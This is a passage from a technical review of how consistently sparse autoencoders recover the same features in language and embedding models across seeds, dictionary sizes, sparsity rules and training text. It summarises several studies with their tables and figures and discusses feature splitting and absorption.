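
The paper also tested whether similar directions represent similar things. A language model described each latent from the text that activated it most strongly, then rated the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. In one pair with a high cosine, both latents responded to the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags, while in a pair with a much lower cosine, one responded to "int"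 and the other to "Image". The ratings come from only 20 pairs in each group, but they suggest that a high cosine usually indicates a shared feature.

The gap between 42% and 75% is harder to interpret because the two studies differ in many ways. Gerasimov and colleagues' survey allows a closer comparison because it includes Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, the same model and dictionary size as in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. At layer 7, 57% of the features were stable, meaning that each reappears in at least 95% of runs, so two runs must share at least 54% of their features on average. The remaining gap could come from using the residual stream instead of an MLP, from ignoring the encoder when matching, or from differences in k and training data. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the 42% and the 75% are best read as results for two particular set-ups.

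Nelson and colleagues obtained a PW-MCC close to Song and colleagues' with a quarter as many latents, but the overlap of active latents was only 0.40. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the PW-MCC was similar, at 0.84, and the overlap was higher, at 0.52, which means the two SAEs shared about 27 of the 40 latents active for each image patch. Since nearly all the other studies compare only directions, their figures probably overstate how similarly two SAEs would explain a particular output.

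### What raises or lowers agreement

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents. The earlier EleutherAI post found the same with a looser rule, which ignored the cosines and counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same partner for it. With 131,000 latents, more than 30% failed even this test. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow.

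The wider survey by Gerasimov and colleagues doesn't show such a simple trend. These are some of their stable fractions as the dictionary grows fourfold:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
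| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

Agreement rises in some rows and falls in others. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M it rises and then drops sharply, while the unstable share jumps from 10% to 47%. This could be because many latents died in the largest SAEs, but that is a guess.

Larger dictionaries may agree less because each latent has less data to learn from. In a TopK SAE with n latents, the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. With k = 64, that is about 0.4% for 16,384 latents and 0.1% for 65,536, so latents in the larger SAE receive a quarter as many examples on average unless researchers train it for longer. This might explain the rows where agreement falls as the dictionary grows, but not those where it rises. Agreement may rise because more latents let the SAE give separate directions to features that a smaller dictionary had to combine in ways that depended on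 the seed. None of these studies tests either explanation directly.

Raising k, the number of active latents, usually lowers agreement. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable features from 62% to 50% and increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Reconstruction improved, with explained variance rising from 0.862 to 0.902, so choosing k for accuracy alone would produce a less reproducible dictionary.

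The largest change is in Lim and colleagues' experiment, where the stable share fell from 56% at k = 128 to 3% at k = 256. Dead latents account for only part of this drop, as the earlier figures for active latents showed. To test whether the fixed cutoff of 0.7 was too strict for these SAEs, Lim and colleagues also set a separate cutoff for each k, based on how similar each latent was to randomly chosen ones. This raised the matching rate at k = 256 to 13% to 15%, still far below the 66% to 84% they found for the smaller values of k.

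A likely reason for the collapse is that 256 active latents is hardly sparse when the activations have only 512 dimensions. With that many active latents, very different sets of directions could reconstruct the activations well. Lim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations but didn't test this one.

Agreement between runs can also fall when k is too small. On Gemma-2-2B, Song and colleagues tried six values from 20 to 640 and found that PW-MCC was highest at 80 and lower at 20 and 40. On Pythia-160M, the best value was 20, the smallest they tried, so an even smaller one might have done better. They suggest that too small a k makes an SAE merge or drop features, while too large a k makes it learn near-duplicates that vary between runs. In artificial data with eight features active at a time, their SAEs recovered the true features best at k = 8. Recovery fell quickly below that value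 and more slowly above it. The number of active features in real activations is unknown, so the explanation is still a conjecture for them.

How many features two runs share depends partly on the layer. In Gerasimov and colleagues' smaller SAEs for GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. It also fell with depth in Gemma-2 2B, from 4% to less than 1%. Pythia-160M doesn't follow this pattern consistently. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement in Pythia-160M was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. The part of the layer matters too. SAEs trained on MLP outputs agreed more than those trained on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

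Paulo and Belrose report that smaller models tend to have more features shared between seeds, with Llama 3 8B at the low end of sharing. But they gave every model about the same number of latents per dimension, so larger models also got larger dictionaries. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size.

Gerasimov and colleagues used the same dictionary sizes for all their models. With 16,384 latents at layer 7, 65% of features were stable in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, compared with 51% in Pythia-160M and 45% in GPT-2. Layer 7 is not equally deep in all three models, so this doesn't show that features are more stable in larger models, but it is evidence against the idea that a larger model makes SAEs less reproducible whatever the dictionary size.

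Lim and colleagues found little trend with model size within the Pythia family. With k = 64 and 16 latents per dimension, the stable share was 64% for Pythia-70m, 67% for Pythia-160m and 56% for Pythia-410m. The Pythia-410m SAEs had half as much training, and longer training generally increases agreement. The GPT-2 SAEs, which also had half as much training, had a stable share of 57%.

### Are ReLU or TopK SAEs more consistent?

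The studies disagree most about how the sparsity rule affects overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even with a similar number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, with 81% of features stable for ReLU and 52% for TopK when just over 60 latents were active. But Song and colleagues compared seven types of SAE and found that TopK had the highest PW-MCC and ReLU the lowest. TopK scored 0.82 and ReLU 0.47 on Pythia-160M, and on Gemma-2-2B they scored 0.79 and 0.57.

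The use of different measures can't be the whole explanation. In Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, 81% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of runs. Even if all those matches were exactly 0.7 and every other latent had a cosine of zero, the average nearest-neighbour cosine would be

0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.54

One-to-one matching usually gives almost the same result as nearest neighbours on real SAEs, so PW-MCC would also be at least about 0.54, and probably much higher. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Pythia scored only 0.47, so the two studies' ReLU SAEs must really differ in how well they agree across seeds. The two studies' TopK results are much easier to reconcile, since a PW-MCC of 0.82 is compatible with a shared fraction of about 75%. The main puzzle is why ReLU SAEs did so badly in Song and colleagues' experiments.

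Dead and rarely active latents are the most likely reason ReLU SAEs score lower. Song and colleagues found many more of them in their ReLU SAEs than in their TopK SAEs, and the similarities between matched ReLU latents had a peak at zero. PW-MCC counts dead latents fully, even though they are useless for interpretation. If active ReLU latents matched as well as TopK latents, at 0.82, and dead ones matched at about 0.15, roughly the level of chance, a dictionary with slightly more than half its latents dead would score 0.47.

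Two other results from the same study support this explanation. JumpReLU SAEs also had many dead latents on Pythia and scored 0.49 there. Gated SAEs had few dead latents and scored 0.74, close to TopK. A Gated SAE uses one set of parameters to decide which latents are active and another to set their strengths, but it relies on a sparsity penalty like a ReLU SAE does, so a penalty doesn't necessarily lead to a low score.

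Still, the explanation remains a conjecture until someone recalculates the scores using only active latents. One reason for doubt is that agreement between Lim and colleagues' SAEs with k = 256 stayed low even after they removed the dead latents. A filter like the one in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* would make the test easy. It keeps only latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, and the exact threshold matters little because the latents fall into two separate groups. Differences in training could also explain why dead latents affected one study more than another. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues' set-up includes an extra loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

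The choice of settings may also have contributed to the gap between TopK and ReLU. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the SAEs they compared may not have had similar numbers of active latents. On Pythia, the best ReLU SAE used the strongest penalty they tried and the best TopK SAE used the smallest k, so both might have scored higher with settings outside that range. But on Gemma, neither of the best settings was at the edge of the range, and TopK still led by 0.22. A wider search might therefore change the size of the gap on Pythia without removing it.

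The network could matter too. Both studies that favour ReLU compared it with TopK on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU came sixth of seven on Pythia but second on Gemma, so changing the network can change a ranking considerably. Training ReLU and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia with the same code would test this directly, but none of the three studies did so.

Reconstruction quality complicates the case for ReLU. With just over 60 active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations and their TopK SAEs explained 89%. An SAE that captures less may have an easier time being consistent. But their results also allow comparisons at nearly equal accuracy:

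| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

ReLU keeps a clear advantage over TopK at an explained variance of about 0.86, although it needs almost three times as many active latents. JumpReLU also beats TopK at 0.902, with only slightly more active latents. So on GPT-2, poorer reconstruction explains some of the difference between ReLU and TopK, but not all of it. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency in their experiments.

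The hard limit on active latents may make TopK less stable because, as Paulo and Belrose point out, the TopK rule is discontinuous. A tiny change in an activation can push one latent out of the top k and bring in another, which may give training more places to get stuck. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost identical results when they applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of each token separately, so the exact form of the limit doesn't seem to matter. However, a type of TopK SAE that must reconstruct well at several values of k was considerably more stable, with 72% of features stable at k = 64 and an explained variance of 0.876. Runs can therefore agree fairly well despite a hard limit if training adds other constraints.

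*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives more direct evidence for the effect of the penalty on total activity by examining the 50 most important latents in each SAE. Runs of ReLU SAEs shared 95% to 100% of these latents in every model. Runs of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs often shared a smaller percentage of the top 50 than of the whole dictionary, by 7 to 53 percentage points. This happened only in models where a single direction accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the activations, and it did not occur in either of the two Gemma models.

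The same study also changed the penalty in a Gated SAE on GPT-2. The usual penalty affects which latents are active but does not directly limit their strengths. Adding a penalty on the strengths raised the shared fraction of the top 50 latents from 11% to 98%. Reconstruction improved slightly, and the average number of active latents rose only from 57 to 60. A weaker penalty gave 89% when it could adjust only the parameters that set the strengths, but 10% when it could act only through the encoder, which helps determine both activity and strength. For these latents, penalizing strengths therefore causes much of the agreement. Whether it also explains the advantage of ReLU across the thousands of other latents in a dictionary is untested.

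## What is shared when dictionary size, architecture or training data differ?

Most runs in the previous section differed only in their seed. But anyone who trains an SAE also has to choose its size, its sparsity rule and the text it learns from, and there is no agreed way to do so. If these choices change the features more than the seed does, agreement between seeds only shows that one set of choices gives repeatable results.

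### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can replace one latent from a smaller dictionary with several more specific ones, rather than just adding new latents. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. Because of splitting, the number of latents is a poor guide to the number of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a warning in the Gemma Scope release that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

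Splitting does little harm if the new latents are easy to find. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a variant that is easier to miss. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE is active on most words that begin with "s", but on "short" a separate latent for that word is active instead. To see whether the "short" latent also carries the information about the first letter, they trained a simple classifier to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent is only about a fifth as similar to this direction as the main latent is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect once they had removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

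Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. Since "short" always starts with "s", a single latent can represent both facts, and the SAE can reconstruct the activation with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the general latent stopped responding when both were present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

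Both effects complicate matching. In the artificial example, the specific latent has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the feature it should represent, so an SAE with absorption and one without it would only just match at the usual cutoff of 0.7. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out what splitting does to a comparison by activity. In their model, all the latents have the same direction, but each new latent is active on only part of the inputs that activated the old one. The similarity between the old latent's activity and a new one's is then

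√(share of the old latent's total squared activity that falls on the new latent's inputs)

For an even split into three, the activity similarity between the old latent and each new one is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. Matching by direction would count all three new latents as identical to the old one, while matching by activity with a threshold of 0.7 would accept none of them. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which gives each new latent a share of the old one. In their idealised example of absorption, the same method assigns the absorbed part of the general latent to the latent that absorbed it. Li found that allowing each latent several partners helped little when comparing SAEs trained from different seeds, but those SAEs had the same number of latents.

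### Moving latents between SAEs of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first uses stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses decoder cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, it classes a latent as new if its highest cosine similarity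 with any latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, because adding such latents tended to reduce the error.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is 2.52, compared with 2.23. So the smaller SAE missed some features altogether, which feature splitting alone can't explain.

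The remaining latents in the larger SAE overlapped with latents in the smaller one, and Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages, alternately adding new latents and swapping overlapping ones, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Sometimes several narrow latents replaced one broad one, but some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

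To see whether such combinations were common, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

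Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of basic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They don't rule out that such a set exists and could be found another way. Their evidence calls for some caution because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts listed for "Einstein" don't fully account for it. The comparison also used only one SAE of each size, so some of the 657 new latents may have been missing from the smaller SAE because of its seed rather than its size.

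### Which features survive as the dictionary grows

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest that there is a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs find more of them, starting with the most common. If so, many features in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one.

The test used two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on about 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger sizes. Matching by activity instead of direction gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

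They also trained some of the Gemini SAEs again from another seed, which shows how much of the loss would have happened without any change of size:

| Latents | Matched in another run of the same size | Matched in every larger size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 55% | 49% |

The smallest SAE's features are highly repeatable across seeds, but about 41% of them have no match in at least one larger SAE. At 32,768 latents, changing the size leaves only slightly more features unmatched than changing the seed. The rows aren't quite comparable, because the smallest SAE is compared with eight larger ones and the largest in the table with only two. Matching is also easier in larger dictionaries because they contain more candidates.

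Peng and colleagues raised k as the dictionaries grew, from 32 for the four smallest sizes to 128 for the two largest, and this contributed to the result. When they replaced the 4,096-latent SAEs with versions that had k = 128, the share of directions that matched in every larger size fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron. This test still didn't hold k constant, because three of the five larger SAEs had k = 64.

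These results are compatible with much of what Leask and colleagues found, because most of a small dictionary can survive in a large one even if the small one is very incomplete. The 2,974 Gemini directions that survived from the 4,096-latent SAE would make up only about 2% of the 131,072-latent dictionary.

Researchers disagree about whether smaller or larger dictionaries contain the more basic features. Leask and colleagues describe the latents of a large SAE as combinations of simpler ones like those in a small SAE. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing a latent from their 4,096-latent SAE as a mixture of directions from their largest SAE, including directions for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. Neither study settles the question, because each starts from one dictionary and describes the other in its terms.

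### Features that vanish and return

Better evidence comes from features whose meaning researchers know in advance. Peng and colleagues took 200,000 English words and looked for the single latent that best detected each first letter and each two-letter beginning. They did the same for the continents and countries of cities, and for the biological classification of species. At every level, from broad categories to narrow ones, average detection was best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. So the largest SAEs did not replace general features with specific ones.

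Some general features did disappear at intermediate sizes. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" was active on words with four different beginnings in the Gemini SAEs:

| Latents | "ah-" | "ab-" | "ap-" | "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" replaced the general "a-" latent on most words with those beginnings, as happens in feature absorption. In the largest SAE, the general latent again fired on nearly all of these words, alongside the latents for the specific beginnings.

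Peng and colleagues explain this with a simpler example. Suppose the activations contain a direction for pets and separate directions for what is specific to dogs and to cats. An SAE with only one latent for these does best by learning a direction close to "pet". With two, it does best by learning "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", and no latent responds to pets in general. With three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. But a text about dogs then needs two active latents instead of one, so separating them requires a large enough k as well as a large enough dictionary.

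The number of active latents, k, may be the more important of the two. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

This could also account for the Einstein latent. Leask and colleagues increased the size of their GPT-2 SAEs 128-fold, but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. If Peng and colleagues are right, a large SAE should learn combinations under these conditions. Applying a meta-SAE to large SAEs with different numbers of active latents would test this explanation.

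Chanin and colleagues were less hopeful, and concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not be enough to eliminate absorption. The table is consistent with that view, since even the largest SAE's general latent missed 7% of words beginning with "ap". The results may also not hold for a language model's internal activations. An embedding model compresses a whole text into one vector, whereas most SAEs work on activations for single tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

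### Different architectures and training objectives

Few experiments match latents between different types of SAE trained on the same activations. The ReLU and TopK comparisons in the previous section match latents between seeds of the same type. They show how repeatable each type is, but two repeatable types could still find different features.

Braun and colleagues directly compared dictionaries from SAEs with different training objectives. They trained end-to-end SAEs to preserve the network's output instead of the activation. To do this, they replaced the activation with the SAE's output, ran the rest of GPT-2, and penalised any change in the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to the next token. This is meant to favour features that affect the network's output over ones that merely account for a lot of variation in the activations.

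"Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning" compares an ordinary SAE with an end-to-end SAE that harms GPT-2's predictions by a similar amount. The ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token, and the end-to-end SAE needed 28. When each end-to-end latent was matched with its nearest neighbour in the ordinary SAE, the average cosine similarity was low, and one group of end-to-end latents had almost no similar latents in the ordinary SAE. This doesn't show that the different training objective caused the mismatch, because end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds also disagree with each other.

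The version that also has to preserve the activations of later layers gives clearer evidence, because its features are similar from seed to seed. Its latents fell into two groups, those with close counterparts in the ordinary SAE and those without. Since both kinds of SAE are fairly repeatable, the second group probably results from the difference in training objectives. Braun and colleagues found one direction that the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully and this version did not. That direction had little effect on the network's output, so leaving it out would make the SAE a worse description of the activations, but perhaps not of how the network uses them.

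A much smaller change of objective can also alter a dictionary substantially. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports adding a penalty on the strengths of active latents to TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents, trained on activations from a GPT-2 layer where one direction accounts for 97% of the variation. The number of latents partly aligned with that direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, while the reconstruction error outside it and the number of active latents each changed by less than 1%. Comparing only error and sparsity would therefore have made the two kinds of SAE seem nearly identical.

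Changing k alone has a milder effect, at least in the embedding models. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with k = 32 to SAEs with k = 128, all with 4,096 latents, and found matches for 72% of the Gemini directions and 80% of the Nemotron ones. For Gemini, 87% matched when only the seed changed.

There is little evidence for most other pairs of architectures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nobody has compared Gated SAEs with SAEs trained end-to-end under matched conditions, even on sparsity, although each needs about half as many active latents as a ReLU SAE.

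### Different training text

An SAE can only learn features that occur in its training text, so SAEs trained on different texts should learn somewhat different features. To measure the difference, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on their full collection of datasets and on four parts of it: the datasets built from Wikipedia, those not built from Wikipedia, and two random groups. Depending on the pair of training sets, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Matching by activity gave a similar range, 22% to 61%.

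The higher figures may be inflated, because all of these pairs except the Wikipedia pair and the random pair have some text in common. The lower figures don't measure the effect of the text alone, because SAEs of this kind also differ between seeds. Peng and colleagues did not report the agreement between seeds at this size, but for Gemini it was 87% at 4,096 latents and 55% at 32,768. A shared fraction near 26% is well below both, so the text probably matters.

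The baseline was principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation they capture. At most 15% of these matched across training sets, and typically about 1%, so similar data doesn't automatically produce similar directions. But this baseline is fairly easy to beat, because when several components capture nearly equal amounts of variation, a small change in the data can turn them into very different directions, even if the space they span stays the same.

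The choice of training text also affects how closely two SAEs agree when they are trained on the same text with different seeds. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when the text is unlike anything the model learned to handle. They had Pythia models that had not been trained to follow instructions generate text for SAE training, starting from only the beginning-of-sequence token. They compared this text with datasets of instructions and answers.

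For Pythia 2.8B, two sparse autoencoders with different seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on text that Pythia 2.8B generated, 23% on text that Pythia 1.4B generated, 22% on each of two instruction collections, and 13% on a third, called FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, they shared 71% on its own text, 69% on text from Pythia 2.8B, 71% on each of the first two instruction collections, and 61% on FLAN.

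This fits the explanation that unfamiliar text causes instability, but FLAN might also be less varied than the other collections, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so small differences mean little. The gap between the two Pythia models is much bigger than any effect of the text, and it is unexplained.

Training on the model's own generated text did not make features more repeatable than training on ordinary web text. Cho and colleagues compared the two in five other models, using the Pile and FineWeb as the web text. In every model, at least one web collection gave higher agreement than the generated text, though usually by only a few percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, both web collections gave 22% and the generated text gave 18%.

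### Separately trained networks

If the networks differ too, cosine similarity no longer works, because the two activation spaces can look like rotated versions of each other or have different numbers of dimensions. Gemini's embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, for example, and Nemotron's have 4,096. Peng and colleagues therefore matched latents by their activity on about 89 million texts, much as Bricken and colleagues had done for two small networks. Of the 131,072 latents in each SAE, about 11,000 (8%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. The 8% figure is a minimum, because the search considered only the most promising candidates for each latent. It also doesn't measure how much the two models differ, since many of the unmatched latents might also have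 no match in a second SAE trained on the same model.

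## Which features reappear, and how much do they matter?

Two runs sharing only 60% of their latents is less worrying if the other 40% do almost nothing. Several studies have therefore compared features that reappear with those that don't by how often they are active, what they respond to, and what happens when researchers remove them.

### Common and rare features

A latent that is active more often has more examples to learn from, so common features should be more consistent between runs. Song and colleagues checked this with two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. They matched the latents one to one and grouped the pairs by how often they were active:

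| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–27,000 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 27,000–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rise from 0.51 to 0.96 exaggerates the trend for typical latents, because the rarest and most common groups together contain only 1% of the pairs. Across the three middle groups, mean similarity rises from 0.74 to 0.89. Similarity also varies a lot within groups. In the second-rarest group, its standard deviation is 0.30, so some rare features have very close counterparts while others have none.

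Song and colleagues think rare features vary between runs because the dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature. They made artificial data with 800 true features in ten equal groups, the most common of which appeared ten times as often as the rarest, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents per group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest gets fewer than two. With so few latents for the rarest group's 80 features, an SAE has to omit or merge nearly all of them, and different runs can do this differently.

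Paulo and Belrose found a less simple relationship in their nine SAEs. The most frequently active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. But between these extremes the trend partly reversed, and many latents without counterparts were active more often than those that appeared in every run.

The two studies define frequency differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose use a latent's frequency in one SAE, while Song and colleagues use the lower of the two frequencies in each pair. Suppose a common latent has no real counterpart in the other SAE, and one-to-one matching pairs it with a leftover latent that is rarely active. Paulo and Belrose would count this poor match as common, while Song and colleagues would count it as rare. The definition Song and colleagues use moves some poor matches into the rare groups, which makes the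 trend look steeper. Recalculating their table with the frequencies from only one run would show how much of the trend remains.

In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Multiplying these averages by the number of features of each kind gives about 38 stable and about three unstable features among the 64 latents active on a typical token. Unstable features make up 10% of the dictionary but account for less than 5% of its activity.

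How strongly a latent activates matters too. Suvorikova and colleagues combine frequency and strength into a latent's energy, the average of its squared activation. They sorted each SAE's latents by energy and divided them into three groups with about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. They then used optimal transport to measure how much each group contributed to the disagreement between seeds, weighting each latent by its share of the energy, which gives weak latents little weight. If all latents matched equally well, the group with 10% of the energy would account for about 10% of the disagreement. Across three small language models and two dictionary sizes, it accounted for 28% to 40%, while the group with half the energy accounted for only 16% to 29%.

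### What happens when researchers remove them

A latent could be weak or rare and still matter to the network, so Gerasimov and colleagues tested importance more directly. They randomly drew N stable latents from a GPT-2 SAE and, separately, 4N unstable ones, using the larger number to make up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. At the average frequencies above, 4N unstable latents are active about 1.6 times as often in total as N stable ones, although stable features have more very strong activations.

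Next, Gerasimov and colleagues ran the SAE on new text, set the chosen latents to zero, and reconstructed each activation from the rest. They calculated the explained variance by comparing these reconstructions with the original activations. To measure the effect on GPT-2, they replaced the original activations with the incomplete reconstructions, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the next-token loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Removing latents can also change the size of a reconstruction, which might disturb the later layers whatever the latents represent, so they also tried rescaling each reconstruction to its original size. They repeated the procedure with ten random draws for each N.

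Removing 4N unstable features barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected the loss. Removing far fewer stable features did much more damage on both measures. This SAE therefore relies mainly on the features that reappear to reconstruct the activations and preserve GPT-2's predictions.

Li found something similar in vision models, using the ablation test to decide which features carry over between seeds. In nine of the ten SAEs with 6,144 latents, the features that passed the test with all four other seeds reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. This was true of only one of the five SAEs with 3,072 latents, and in two of the others, the features that passed did worse than most of the random sets. In these smaller SAEs, 58% of the sampled features passed, so the random sets must have contained many of the same features, which makes a large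 difference harder to find.

The main limitation of Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment is that it averages the change in loss over all tokens. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and removing it makes the correct next token seven times less likely there. This adds about 2 to the loss on that token, which is a large effect, but only 0.0002 to the average loss. Low average impact therefore doesn't show that a feature is unimportant on the rare inputs where it is active, and those inputs are the ones that matter when looking for rare but dangerous behaviour. The experiment also removes latents in large random groups, so a few important unstable features could go unnoticed among many unimportant ones. A better test would measure the change in loss for each latent separately, and only on tokens where it is active.

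It is also unclear whether unstable features are unstable because of their low importance. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it pushes every run strongly towards the directions that account for a lot of variation. It pushes much less strongly towards other directions, so chance has more influence on which of those a run learns.

Unstable features can still help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs and used the most reproducible ones as the starting point for a new SAE. After a little more training, some of these had turned into less reproducible directions, which would be surprising if such directions were only noise. But an SAE that started from the least reproducible features explained less variance after the same amount of training than one that started from random weights.

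### What stable and unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared how well stable and unstable features can be explained. They gave a language model passages that activated a feature and had it write a short explanation. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 14 other passages would activate the feature, and the share it got right is the detection score. Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score.

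Many unstable features respond to the spelling of words, such as "Tor", "Tro", "wr", "wa", "por" or "po" at the start of a word. Others respond to punctuation or formatting. Stable features more often respond to a phrase, a grammatical role or a broader meaning, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, or words related to peace and calmness.

To measure the difference, they counted certain words in the explanations, leaving out explanations with a detection score of 0.7 or less:

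| Word in the explanation | Features in under 5% of other runs | Features in 5–10% | Features in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |

The middle column shows that features found in just 5% to 10% of runs differ a lot from those that almost never reappear. Features based on spelling are therefore especially common among those that almost never reappear. A feature for a word fragment can still be stable, however. Because the table covers 6,547 stable features and only 1,020 from the least stable group, "substring" appears in the explanations of more stable features (about 740) than least stable ones (about 400).

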